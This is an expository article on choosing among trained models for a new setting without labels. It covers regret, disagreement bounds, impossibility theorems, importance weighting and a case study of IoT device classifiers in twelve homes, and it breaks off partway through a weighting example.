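# Choosing a model for a new setting without labels, and why drift over time can spoil the choice

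## The selection problem and what unlabelled data can say about it

Model selection in machine learning means picking one trained model out of several for a particular use. The standard procedure is to gather examples from the place of use, have people supply the correct answer for each, run every model on the examples and keep the model that gets the most right. Researchers call the correct answers labels, or ground truth, and collecting them takes the most work. A hospital that wants to know which of five programs best detects pneumonia on its own X-rays first needs radiologists to read several hundred of them. If the radiologists don't have time, the hospital has to choose using other evidence.

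This situation has become common because so many ready-made models are available. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) counted over 1.9 million pretrained models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and noted growing collections for single fields such as wildlife monitoring and medicine. People who download these models often know little or nothing about the data used to build them.

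The candidate pool is the set of finished models to choose from. The context is the place, population or period in which the chosen model will be used, such as one home, one hospital or one year. Source data are labelled data from known contexts, and target data are unlabelled data from the new context. Label-free selection means choosing a model from the pool without labels from the new context, though labels from other places or earlier periods may be available.

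Choosing the model that scores best on the source data works only sometimes. Kay and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy in a new context rises linearly with accuracy in the old one, and others in which the two are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in VisDA, a contest in transferring image classifiers from synthetic to real pictures. The organisers could not publish the test labels, and the labelled training pictures were too unlike the test pictures to guide a choice, so they released a third labelled set, different from both, for model selection alone.

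### Accuracy, regret and an example with three models

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right. In this example, someone chooses a model from a pool of three based on a validation period, then uses it in a later deployment period.

| Model | Accuracy in validation | Accuracy in deployment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.74 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 |

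The oracle choice is the most accurate model for a given period, judged by the true labels. It is A in validation and B in deployment. Regret is the accuracy lost by using the chosen model instead of the oracle choice, so choosing A gives a regret of 0 in validation and 0.05 in deployment. Regret is useful for benchmarks, where labels are available, but it can't be computed in a new setting without them.

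A selection error is any choice that differs from the oracle choice, whatever its regret. Using either A or C in deployment is a selection error, but C's regret is only 0.01. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses both measures for this reason, and calls a choice high-regret if its regret exceeds two accuracy points. By that standard, A is a high-regret choice in deployment, but C is not. Counting selection errors alone makes choosing from a pool of nearly tied models look much riskier than it is.

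A ranking reversal occurs when two models change order between one period or context and another. In the example, A reverses with both B and C, while B stays ahead of C. Kendall's tau, a common summary of such changes, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, which here is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

If every model had lost 0.10 instead, the later scores would be 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70. The average fall would be larger than the one in the table, but the order would be unchanged and the regret would be zero. So the size of a fall is poor evidence about whether the chosen model is still the best. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) compared the ranking of traffic forecasters under normal conditions with their ranking after several shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. On two road-sensor datasets, tau never fell below 0.905. On a third, it dropped to 0.333 at weekends, when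 a plain historical average overtook both large pretrained forecasters. The measured severity of the shift did not distinguish that case from the others.

### Choosing takes less than estimating

Much of the work on evaluation without labels tries to estimate accuracy, the share of new inputs that a model will get right. To choose between models, it is enough to know which one is most accurate. A method that overrates every model by 0.10 might put the deployment accuracies at 0.84, 0.89 and 0.88. These estimates are poor, but they still correctly identify B as the best model. Another method might be off by only 0.03, but in opposite directions, putting A at 0.77 and B at 0.76. Someone using it would pick A over B and lose 0.05 in accuracy. An error common to all candidates cancels in the comparison, so only errors in the estimated gaps between them can affect the choice.

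Han, Huang and Wang (2024) prove a lemma in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* that if someone picks between two models by estimated loss, the regret is at most the error in the estimated gap between their losses. If the pick is right, the regret is zero. If it is wrong, the estimated and true gaps have opposite signs, so they differ by at least the size of the true gap, which is the regret. In the example, the estimated lead of A was +0.01 and the true lead was −0.05, so the estimate was off by 0.06, which is more than the regret of 0.05.

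Measuring the gap between two models directly also helps when labels exist. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers, each about 80% accurate, disagree on a tenth of all inputs. If someone tests each on its own sample of 1,000 labelled inputs and subtracts one accuracy from the other, the typical sampling error of the difference is about 0.018. Testing both on the same 1,000 inputs reduces that error to about 0.010, because the inputs on which they agree add no noise to the difference. For one class of regression problems, Han and colleagues show that comparing losses directly gives a sharper guarantee than any method that estimates each model's loss separately and picks the lower one.

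### Splitting the later regret in two

Write V(m) for the accuracy of model m in the validation period and L(m) for its accuracy later. Let s be the model chosen and o the one that turns out best in deployment. The later regret is L(o) − L(s). Adding and subtracting the validation accuracies gives an identity:

L(o) − L(s) = [V(o) − V(s)] + [(L(o) − V(o)) − (L(s) − V(s))]

The later regret is thus the gap in validation score between the later best model and the chosen model, plus the change in that gap caused by drift. The validation gap is never more than the validation regret, because no model scored above the validation best.

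For A, the old gap is 0.84 − 0.86 = −0.02. B then lost 0.05 and A lost 0.12, a change of 0.07 in B's favour. Adding this change to the old gap gives the regret of 0.05. C had a validation regret of 0.06 and was 0.04 behind B, but B then lost 0.03 more than C did, so C's later regret is only 0.01. Drift can therefore also reduce the regret from a poor choice.

A better selection method can shrink only the old gap. Somebody with every label from the validation period would have correctly chosen A and still lost 0.05 in deployment. A choice is safe from drift if its lead is larger than any change in the gaps between models, however far all the scores fall together. A led B by 0.02, so B could overtake it only if drift lowered A's score by over 0.02 more than it lowered B's.

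This calculation treats the accuracies as exact, but real scores come from finite samples. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a check on updates to clinical models, repeats the well-known point that the winning model's validation score is too optimistic because it is the highest of many noisy scores, even though the score of a single model fixed in advance is unbiased. Some of A's fall from 0.86 might therefore be due to a lucky validation score rather than drift.

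An experiment can separate the two effects by matching validation and test conditions in one arm and making them differ in another. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) did this with sensor-style data from which the researchers had deleted values, either at scattered points or in blocks. On tests with scattered gaps, choosing on validation data that also had scattered gaps left a regret of 2.06 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class). Choosing on data with block gaps raised the regret to 3.89 points, so roughly half of that larger regret was present even when the conditions matched.

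### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. A doctor who moves from a university town to a retirement town sees older patients, but the same findings in a patient of the same age still point to the same illness.

Under label shift, the label frequencies change, but the inputs with each label look the same as before. For example, a larger share of the people in a waiting room have influenza in January than in September, but the symptoms of influenza are the same. A cough is therefore more likely to mean influenza in January. Label shift changes how an input should be interpreted, but only through the change in label frequencies.

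Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, when a government changes which expenses taxpayers may deduct, the correct label for the same receipt can change from "deductible" to "not deductible". Any of these changes counts as temporal drift when it happens over time rather than between places.

The scores in the three-model table could come from either covariate shift or concept drift. Suppose patients under 65 make up 80% of the validation data and 40% of the deployment data. Suppose also that A's accuracy is 0.92 on the younger patients and 0.62 on the older ones, B's is 0.865 and 0.74, and C's is 0.81 and 0.76. These figures reproduce every score in the table, in both periods, without any model getting worse on either group. That would be pure covariate shift. The same scores could also arise if the age mix stayed the same and the right answers changed,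 which would be concept drift.

### What disagreement shows, and what it leaves open

Even without labels, target data show how the inputs differ from the source data. Running the candidate models on them also shows how confident each model is and where the models disagree. The disagreement rate of two models is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines it as an average over inputs, counting 1 where the two predictions differ and 0 where they match, so computing it requires no labels.

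If two yes-or-no classifiers, A and B, disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs, they are both right or both wrong on the other 900, so only the 100 affect the gap in accuracy. Exactly one classifier is right on each of those. If A is right on r of them, A's accuracy minus B's is (2r − 100)/1,000, which is between −0.10 and +0.10. Their accuracies therefore differ by at most the disagreement rate. With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong on an input where they disagree, but such inputs add nothing to the gap, so the bound still holds.

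The regret of any choice is therefore at most its largest disagreement rate with another model in the pool. If every pair agrees on 99% of the target data, no choice among them can have a regret above 0.01 on that data, even if all of them are badly wrong.

Unlabelled data alone can't show the direction of the gap. If A is right on 70 of the 100 disputed inputs, it leads by 0.04, and if it is right on 30, it trails by 0.04. The inputs, predictions, confidences and disagreement rate are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the unlabelled data can distinguish them.

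The unlabelled target data could be the same whether A is right on all 100 disputed inputs or B is. A deterministic rule that uses only those data would therefore choose the same model in both cases, and in one of them its regret would be 0.10. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case expected regret to 0.05. No rule can guarantee an expected regret below half the disagreement rate without an assumption about the labels.

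### The impossibility results

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove the general version for estimating accuracy. An evaluator who has perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the target inputs can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if that knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, determines a unique relation between input and label in the target. The proof is by construction. If two different relations both fit, one can build a classifier that, wherever they differ, gives the answer less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error is strictly higher under the first relation, but the evaluator cannot tell which relation holds. Selection requires slightly less, since the labels matter only where candidates disagree, and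 there only for determining which candidate is right more often, but the 70-or-30 case shows that even this requirement is not met automatically.

No single method therefore works for every kind of shift, as Garg and colleagues note. They illustrate this with two bell curves, but a medical example can also show how the type of shift changes which model is better. In the source data, half the patients have influenza. Of those who do, 80% cough, and of those who do not, 20% cough. Model 1 predicts influenza for anyone who coughs, and model 2 predicts it for everybody. In the new clinic, 74% of patients cough. Under covariate shift, 80% of patients who cough still have influenza, as do 20% of those who do not cough, so model 1 has an accuracy of 0.80 and model 2 has an accuracy of 0.644. Under label shift, 90% of patients must have influenza for 74% to cough, so model 1 has an accuracy of 0.80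 and model 2 has an accuracy of 0.90. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which model is better.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions used to justify learning a classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target data: covariate shift, closeness of the two input distributions, and a classifier in the family under consideration that does well on both source and target. The last two together suffice, but covariate shift combined with only one of them does not. In either case, for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a labelling under which the algorithm errs on at least half the target inputs with probability at least one half.

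Their proof uses the same idea of indistinguishable worlds. The source inputs lie on the odd points of a fine grid and the target inputs on the even points. The two sets can be arbitrarily close, but covariate shift holds trivially because they share no input whose labels could conflict. In one world every even point has label 1, and in the other every even point has label 0. Whatever the algorithm outputs, its errors in the two worlds add up to 1.

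Ben-David and colleagues also give two cases that amount to a selection problem with two candidates. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those from 0.85 to 0.95, which have label 0. The first candidate answers 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, and is wrong on 5% of the source data. The second answers 1 everywhere and is wrong on 10%. The target inputs all lie above 0.95. Someone who gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target will prefer the second candidate, which is right on every target input if the source labels still apply there. If the target labels are the opposite, the second candidate is wrong on every target input, and the first, which is the naive choice by source score, is right on all of them.

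*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a newer technique, prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. Guaranteeing that probability for every class in a new context, without labels and without making the lists uselessly long, requires a restriction on how labels depend on inputs in that context.

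### Assumptions that get round it

The mathematics is cleanest under covariate shift with overlapping inputs. Weighting each source example by its input's frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the source data makes the weighted source accuracy equal the target accuracy on average. In the age example, the share of younger patients falls from 80% to 40%, so they get weight 0.5, while the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, so they get weight 3. The weighted validation scores are 0.74, 0.79 and 0.78, so B is chosen without any labels from the deployment period. The inputs must overlap because no weight could make up for a lack of older patients in the source data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) states this condition as an upper bound on the ratio between the two input densities. You et al. warn that raw images and text probably violate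 it, in which case the weights can grow without limit, so they compute the weights on a model's learned features instead.

Even when the source and target data overlap, there may be too few examples to learn from. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed for learning grows without bound as the range of possible inputs grows, although most of them can be unlabelled. The source labels may also come from a skewed selection of cases. Ulichney and Coston point out that a hospital learns many outcomes only for the patients whom doctors decided to test or treat, so their estimator has to correct for that decision as well as for the new population.

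Under label shift, the weights apply to classes instead of inputs, and the unknown is how common each class has become. We can work this out from a classifier's predictions. In the waiting room, model 1 predicts "influenza" for 80% of true cases and 20% of other patients. If it now predicts "influenza" for 74% of all patients, the share of true cases must be (0.74 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.90. Garg and colleagues give the general condition for this to work, which is that the inputs typical of one class must not be a mixture of those typical of the others.

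Most methods that score each candidate on its own rely on some version of the assumption that models are calibrated. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. If that holds in the new setting, its average confidence there equals its accuracy. Garg and colleagues note that deep models calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new domain. Overconfidence does not affect the choice if every model is overconfident by the same amount, but unequal overconfidence can. If A is overconfident by 0.08 and B by 0.02, and their average confidences in deployment are 0.82 and 0.81, A looks better even though its accuracy is 0.74 and B's is 0.79.

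If the models' errors are independent, their accuracies can be estimated without labels from how often they agree. A model's edge here means twice its accuracy minus one. In deployment the edges of A, B and C are 0.48, 0.58 and 0.56. When the models answer yes or no, twice the agreement rate of any pair, minus one, equals the product of their edges. Three models give three agreement rates, which determine the three unknown edges and therefore the accuracies, provided that each model beats chance. The Dawid–Skene model, first designed for combining doctors' judgements and now a starting point for Kay and colleagues, extends the idea to many classes by using a table for each classifier of how often it mistakes one class for another.

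Models that learned from similar data are unlikely to make independent errors. If the errors of A and B were independent, at accuracies of 0.74 and 0.79, the two models would disagree on 36% of inputs. If models of that quality disagree on only 10%, they are making many of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter for every method that compares the candidates using a consensus label, which replaces the missing label with the pool's majority or averaged answer. When A and C share a mistake, the consensus is wrong and the method counts B's correct answer as an error.

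The target data are rarely enough to determine which assumption applies. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes types of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, and Ulichney and Coston list covariate shift among the assumptions that cannot be tested directly with observable data. Some combinations of assumptions do contradict the evidence, as with the agreement rates above, but the case for an assumption mostly has to come from knowledge of the setting, such as whether the clinic moved, whether it is January, or whether the tax law changed.

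### Why today's sample cannot show tomorrow's relation

All four assumptions concern a target from which someone already has inputs, but a deployed model also receives later ones. A sample collected today may show that the patients are older than last year's, and it may justify choosing B over A for today, but it contains no information about changes that happen afterwards.

A fresh unlabelled sample taken after the change may not help either. Han and colleagues study a case in which the relation between input and label changes but the distribution of inputs does not, so the unlabelled data show no change. In the earlier example, two classifiers disagree on 100 of 1,000 inputs. If A is right on 70 of those this year and on 30 next year because the rules for the correct answer have changed, its lead goes from +0.04 to −0.04, while the inputs, the predictions and the disagreement rate stay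 the same. Reweighting fails for the same reason. With an unchanged input mix every weight is 1, so the weighted scores in the three-model example remain 0.86, 0.84 and 0.80 after the true scores have become 0.74, 0.79 and 0.78.

The unlabelled data still limit the difference in accuracy between those two classifiers. As long as they disagree on 10% of cases, concept drift cannot make the difference larger than 0.10. Finding out which classifier is more accurate requires either labels from the later period or grounds for believing that the relation between inputs and labels changes slowly. Evidence for slow change can come only from periods whose labels have already arrived.

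## A measured case: choosing a traffic classifier for an unseen home

Internet providers have a reason to choose models without labels. Many connected household devices, such as cameras, plugs and speakers, have weak passwords or open ports, and a provider could warn households about these devices if it knew who owned them. But the devices sit behind the home router, so the provider receives only the household's combined traffic and needs a classifier to work out which device produced which part. It can persuade a few customers to label their devices, but not thousands. In *Quantifying and Managing Impacts of Concept Drifts on IoT Traffic Inference*, Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues (2023) measured how well classifiers trained in some homes work in others. Pashamokhtari's doctoral thesis from the same project, *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference*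 (2023), added a way to choose among the classifiers without labels from the new home.

### Twelve homes with the same devices

The traffic came from twelve homes in Japan belonging to volunteers who worked for the contractor that collected it. Each home received one each of the same 24 device types, including cameras, smart speakers, lightbulbs, a printer and a vacuum cleaner. Over 47 days the homes produced about 6.3 million flow records. Each record summarises one connection, which the researchers described with 28 numbers covering its packets, bytes, timing and protocol. They also captured the raw traffic inside each home, before the router had mixed it, which gave them the true label of every record.

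Because every home had the same devices, the homes differed mainly in how people configured and used them. For example, a camera sends more data at high resolution than at low resolution. Real customers also own different devices, so a provider's homes would probably differ more than the homes in this study.

For each home, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees and gives each answer a confidence score. They used the first 30 days for training and the remaining 17 for testing. Every model did worse in the second period, even in its own home. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the 24 device types, fell by between about 6% and 27%, with a mean fall of about 13%. The researchers attribute such drift over time largely to automatic software updates.

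Moving a model to another home also usually hurt accuracy. In home 4, the home's own model had an accuracy of 0.87 in the test period, and the best of the other eleven had 0.72. In home 12, however, a neighbour's model beat the home's own by 0.85 to 0.81, and in home 5, eight of the other models did better than the one trained there. A provider therefore can't assume that a model trained in a home is the best one for that home.

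### The best model changed in nine runs out of ten

To simulate a provider with few labelled homes, Pashamokhtari and colleagues drew five homes at random as "seen" and treated the other seven as "unseen". They trained one model on each seen home, then picked the best of these five models for each unseen home. They repeated this ten times with different draws.

The researchers used true labels to choose a model for each unseen home. They ran all five models on the home's traffic from the first month, compared the predictions with the real devices and kept the most accurate model. A real provider could not do this, but it left the choice with no validation regret, so any selection error in the later period must come from the change of period rather than from missing labels.

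In nine of the ten runs, at least one unseen home had a different best model in the test period. Each run contained seven choices, so between 9 and 63 of the 70 choices went wrong, or 13% to 90%. The paper does not report the rate per home.

The range narrows if we assume that each home's best model changed with the same probability p, independently of the other homes. The chance that a run of seven has at least one change is then 1 − (1 − p)⁷. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives p = 0.28, or about 20 of the 70 choices. With only ten runs, this estimate is rough. If the runs are also independent, a 95% interval for the share of runs with a change goes from about 55% to nearly 100%, which corresponds to p between about 0.11 and 0.57. Even that interval is too narrow, because the ten runs reuse the same twelve homes and 47 days, so one unstable home can affect several runs.

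The 28% is still well below what would follow if the first month were no guide. With five candidates and no connection between the two periods, the best model would change in about 80% of homes. So the first month's winner was probably still the best in most homes, but a provider choosing for many homes at once should expect some of its choices to have gone wrong within weeks. The paper gives no regret for the homes whose best model changed, so some of the changes may have been between models that were almost tied. (A later section compares this rate with those measured elsewhere.)

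### One global model against one model per home

A simpler option is to train a single global model on the pooled labelled traffic of all five seen homes, which leaves the provider no model to choose. Separate models can each fit one home closely, while a global model has to fit them all. They are also easier to maintain, because a newly labelled home needs only one small new model instead of a retraining on everything. However, a model trained on a single home may learn that home's peculiarities, which is the reason to pool. In this experiment, the global model also had five homes' records to learn from, while each home model had only one home's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

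The table gives the average accuracy on unseen homes in the test period over the ten runs. Every choice in it used true labels.

| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the five home models, chosen once | 0.783 |
| Global model, no choice | 0.818 |
| Best of all six models, chosen once | 0.816 |
| Best of all six models, chosen again each day | 0.826 |

The global model beat the best home model in all ten runs. In half of the runs, however, a home model did better than the global model in at least one individual home. In the second run, for instance, the model from home 9 had an accuracy of 0.860 in home 2, compared with 0.822 for the global model. Pashamokhtari and colleagues therefore added the global model to the pool as a sixth candidate and chose among all six.

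Using every label from the first month to choose between the global model and all the home models for each home scored 0.816 on average, slightly below the 0.818 from always using the global model. Choosing did worse in eight of the ten runs. The chosen model was by construction at least as accurate as the global one in the first month, so any advantage it had must have disappeared or reversed afterwards. The differences were under 0.01 in every run, but they show that selection may not be worthwhile, even with perfect labels from the validation period, when one candidate is good nearly everywhere.

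### Choosing again every day

One response to drift is to repeat the model selection. The researchers re-selected a model for each unseen home every day, again using true labels. They used a sliding window of about a month because some homes produced only a few records on some days. Average accuracy rose to 0.826.

Daily re-selection improved accuracy over the single choice by about 0.01 on average. It did better in seven runs and worse in three, and about a third of the total gain came from one run, where accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.851. Compared with the global model, daily re-selection did better in six runs and worse in four.

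The researchers also compared daily re-selection with the single choice on each home-day (one home on one day). Averaged over the runs, daily re-selection was more accurate on 17 home-days, less accurate on 11, and equally accurate on 146, or about five in six. Three homes accounted for 13 of the 17 improvements.

The paper reports that daily re-selection won by an average of 0.004 on 17 home-days and lost by an average of 0.002 on 11. Over all 174 home-days, those margins give an average gain of about 0.0003, not the 0.010 in the table, which would require winning margins of around 0.1. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from different ways of averaging. The benefit of daily re-selection in this study was therefore somewhere between almost nothing and one accuracy point.

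The paper's conclusion sounds much more favourable, describing the dynamic method as "improving the baseline inference by 20%". The 20% is the share of home-days on which the daily procedure picked a home model instead of the global one. Accuracy rose only from 0.818 to 0.826, a relative improvement of 1%. It may not have improved on every home-day in that 20%, because a model that was best over the past month can still do worse than the global model on a given day.

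### Choosing by the distance between score distributions

All of these choices needed labels from the unseen home. In the fifth chapter of the thesis, Pashamokhtari replaces the labels with the models' confidence scores. The idea is that a model should work well in a new home if the home's traffic resembles the traffic it learned from. Comparing the traffic directly would mean comparing distributions over 28 features, which is slow and statistically difficult. The scores reduce each record to one number, and distributions of single numbers are easy to compare.

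For each candidate model, Pashamokhtari splits the labelled records from the model's own home into ten parts, trains on nine, records the confidence scores on the tenth, and repeats until every part has had its turn. This ten-fold cross-validation matters because a model tends to be too confident about records it has already learned from. Together, the ten sets of scores form the model's reference distribution. Pashamokhtari then runs the model on the unseen home's unlabelled traffic, collects its scores there, and measures the distance between the two distributions. The model with the smallest distance is selected.

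The thesis tries four measures of distance:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 20% of a model's scores fall below 0.8 in its own home and 35% do in the new one, the gap at 0.8 is 0.15, and the distance is the largest such gap at any score.
- Wasserstein, which the thesis calls Kantorovich–Rubinstein, adds up the gaps along the whole range, so a small difference everywhere can count as much as a large one at a single point.
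- Epps–Singleton compares the Fourier transforms of the two distributions.
- Jensen–Shannon sorts the scores into ten bins of width 0.1 and measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two.

In one of the thesis's examples, the candidates for unseen home 7 are the models from homes 3 and 8. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.04 for the home 3 model and 0.13 for the home 8 model, so the rule selects the home 3 model. For home 10, also unseen, the home 3 model has a distance of 0.40, and the rule selects the home 8 model.

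The distance measures how much a model's confidence has changed, not how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time in both its original home and the new one, with identical scores, while another drops from 90% to 80% and its scores shift. The rule picks the first model, which is 10 percentage points less accurate in the new home. The rule also treats a rise in confidence the same as a fall, since both increase the distance. And if a software update leads a model to mistake one device for another with its usual confidence, the distance won't reflect the mistake. For the rule to find the best model, similar scores have to mean similar traffic, similar traffic has to have similar labels, and the candidates have to be about equally accurate in their original homes.

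### How close it came to the ideal choice

Pashamokhtari reports the results as the selected model's accuracy divided by that of the ideal model, which is chosen using true labels. The baseline is a random pick from the six candidates. The table shows averages over the same ten runs.

| Selection rule | Chosen again each day | Chosen once |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| Wasserstein | 0.912 | 0.925 |
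| Epps–Singleton | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Random pick | 0.925 | 0.933 |

A ratio of 0.94 is only slightly better than the 0.925 that a random pick gets. Any rule would score high here because the candidates did not differ much on average. The best distance improved on chance by 0.015 with daily re-selection and by 0.012 without it, or roughly one accuracy point. Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon did worse than chance in both columns.

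Even the advantage of the best distance is uncertain. With daily re-selection, Epps–Singleton beat the random pick in six runs and lost in four. Its lead was 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.010 estimated from the spread across runs, which doesn't account for the homes that the runs share. With a single choice, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and the random pick won five runs each. It also took labels to find out which of the four distances did best, so nobody could have known beforehand which one to use.

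Some single-choice ratios in individual runs exceed 1, such as 1.012 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov in one run, because the "ideal" model in that column is the oracle choice for the first month, while the accuracies come from the test period. In the earlier three-model example, picking B instead of A would give a ratio of 0.79/0.74, or 1.07. For the same reason, the higher averages in the second column don't mean a single choice is better than a daily one. That column's denominator is lower, 0.816 instead of 0.826, and multiplying the ratios by their denominators gives an accuracy of about 0.77 for the better distances in either column.

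The thesis leaves out the most useful comparison, which is with always choosing the global model. That requires no labels from the new home, no unlabelled data and no distances, and its accuracy was 0.818. This is 99% of the ideal with daily re-selection, compared with 94% for the best distance. Selecting by Epps–Singleton gave lower accuracy than the global model in all ten runs. A provider with these six candidates would have lost about four accuracy points by using the label-free method instead of the global model.

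With true labels, fixing the choice in the first month instead of renewing it daily lowered accuracy by about 0.01. Choosing without labels, using the best distance, lowered it by about 0.05. The first figure may be somewhat low, because the daily choice was based on the preceding month and was not always the best model for that day. Still, in this study, not knowing which model was best reduced accuracy more than the later change in which model was best.

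Pashamokhtari also repeats the test with the F1 score, which here combines the share of reported device types that are in the home with the share of the home's device types that the model finds. The ratios are higher, with 0.992 for the best distance with daily re-selection, but the random pick gets 0.988, so almost any candidate is good enough for listing the devices in a home. The distances also rank differently. With a single choice, Wasserstein has the best F1 ratio, 1.001, although it did worse than the random pick on accuracy.

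### Where the idea came from, and what followed

The score-distance rule goes back to *Classifying and Counting with Recurrent Contexts* (Reis, Maletzke and colleagues, 2018), which deals with data streams whose labels never arrive. Reis and colleagues assumed that the distribution may change over time but always switches to one of a handful of known distributions, or contexts, with only the proportions of the classes free to vary. Under that assumption, one of the known contexts must be the right one, and a small distance is good evidence for it.

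A new home may not resemble any earlier one. Home 4 seems to have had no good match among the other eleven homes, let alone among the five available in a run, since none of their models came within 0.15 of its local model. The rule still picks a model there, because one distance is always the smallest. A provider could set a limit on the distance and use the global model when every available home model exceeds it. The thesis does not test this, and setting the limit would require labelled homes.

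By 2026 the same group had moved from choosing among old models to retraining one. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, describe the journal version of the 2023 work as an early strategy of "limited efficacy" and argue that selection by score similarity can't handle new kinds of drift. They don't test the old method against the new one, but their argument is sound, because if a software update produces traffic that no candidate has learned from, even the oracle choice may be poor.

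Their data cover a much longer period, with three months of training followed by two years of deployment, and include 21 device types in one laboratory. The performance of a single random forest, left unchanged, began to decline around the middle of the first year and partly recovered late in the second. It showed no significant drop on six device types, declined on eleven, and fell and then recovered on four. One smart-home hub became hard to recognise in February 2023 and easy again in August, although its traffic had not returned to the old pattern. When choosing among several models, changes like these could make one the wrong choice for some months and the right one again later, so a 17-day test period shows only a little of how rankings change over time.

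Azizi and colleagues labelled a random 0.1% of each week's traffic, about 33 records, and retrained the model on everything labelled so far. This kept the average F1 score at 0.897 over the two years, compared with 0.974 on validation data from the training months. They studied only one site, so they did not measure how well such a model would work in an unseen home.

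## Scoring each candidate on its own

Pashamokhtari's rule for household traffic rates each model by the distance between two distributions of its confidence scores, without comparing its answers with other models' answers. Many other methods also rate one model at a time. They differ in which data they use and in what must stay the same between the old context and the new one.

### Keeping the source ranking

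The default is to test every candidate on held-out source data and keep the most accurate one. This requires no data from the new setting, and it works as long as the model that is most accurate on the source data is also the most accurate in the new setting.

In 2021, Miller and colleagues found support for this default. Across a wide range of image classifiers, accuracy on shifted data rose linearly with accuracy on the original data. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to select by source accuracy, but also cites studies that contradict it.

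A rising line preserves the order of the models, but real models scatter around it. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and each model typically lands 2 points above or below it, independently of the others. Two models six points apart on the source data then swap order about 2% of the time, and two models one point apart swap about 36% of the time. The correlation can therefore be high across a pool that runs from poor to excellent models and still give little help in choosing between the best two.

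*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) addresses a related problem in language models. Models that do better on data like their training data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data, so any two tests on unfamiliar data will look correlated. The study uses regression to remove the part of each result that performance on familiar data predicts, then correlates what is left. In model selection, a source test can't predict this remaining part of the new ranking.

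You et al. measured how much accuracy is lost by the default of choosing the model with the lowest source error in domain adaptation, where training uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data together. One pool of candidates contained differently tuned versions of a digit classifier, with labelled street-view photographs as the source and handwritten digits as the target. The version with the lowest source error got 77.6% of the handwritten digits right, while the best version got 93.5%. The default lost at most 1.4 points when the source and target were photographs of the same office objects taken with different cameras.

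The correlation between old and new accuracy can even be negative if the candidates differ mainly in how heavily they rely on a cue that works only in the source. For example, one hospital might use its portable X-ray machine only for the sickest patients. A model that treats the machine's images as a sign of severe illness will do well there, but badly at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. *TS-OOD* (2025) points out that the evidence from Miller and colleagues covers only limited visual shifts and artificial noise, so it doesn't establish what happens under more severe shifts.

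Even so, the default of choosing by source error compares well with the alternatives in recent work. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of hot rolling and heatsinks, then applied them to new ranges of design parameters. They combined four adaptation methods with three rules for choosing a model, and report the best pairing for each of 13 combinations of task and network type. The best pairing used source error in six cases, importance weighting in four, and a refinement called deep embedded validation in three.

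### Importance weighting

A model's target risk is its average loss on the target data. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. Write p(x) for how common input x is in the source, q(x) for how common it is in the target, and ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on x. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same in both places, so

target risk = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x)

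The last expression is an average over the source, with each loss weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weighted mean of the losses in a labelled source sample therefore equals the target risk on average, as long as the inputs overlap.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single sample. In the earlier example with two age groups, model A was right on 92% of younger patients and 62% of older ones, and model B on 86.5% and 74%. Older patients make up 60% of the target, so B is more accurate on the target, at 79% compared with 74% for A. The table compares two samples of 1,000 labelled source patients, one from a clinic where 20% of the patients are older and one from a clinic where only 1% are.

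| | 200 older patients | 10 older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a younger patient | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weight of an older patient | 3 | 60 |
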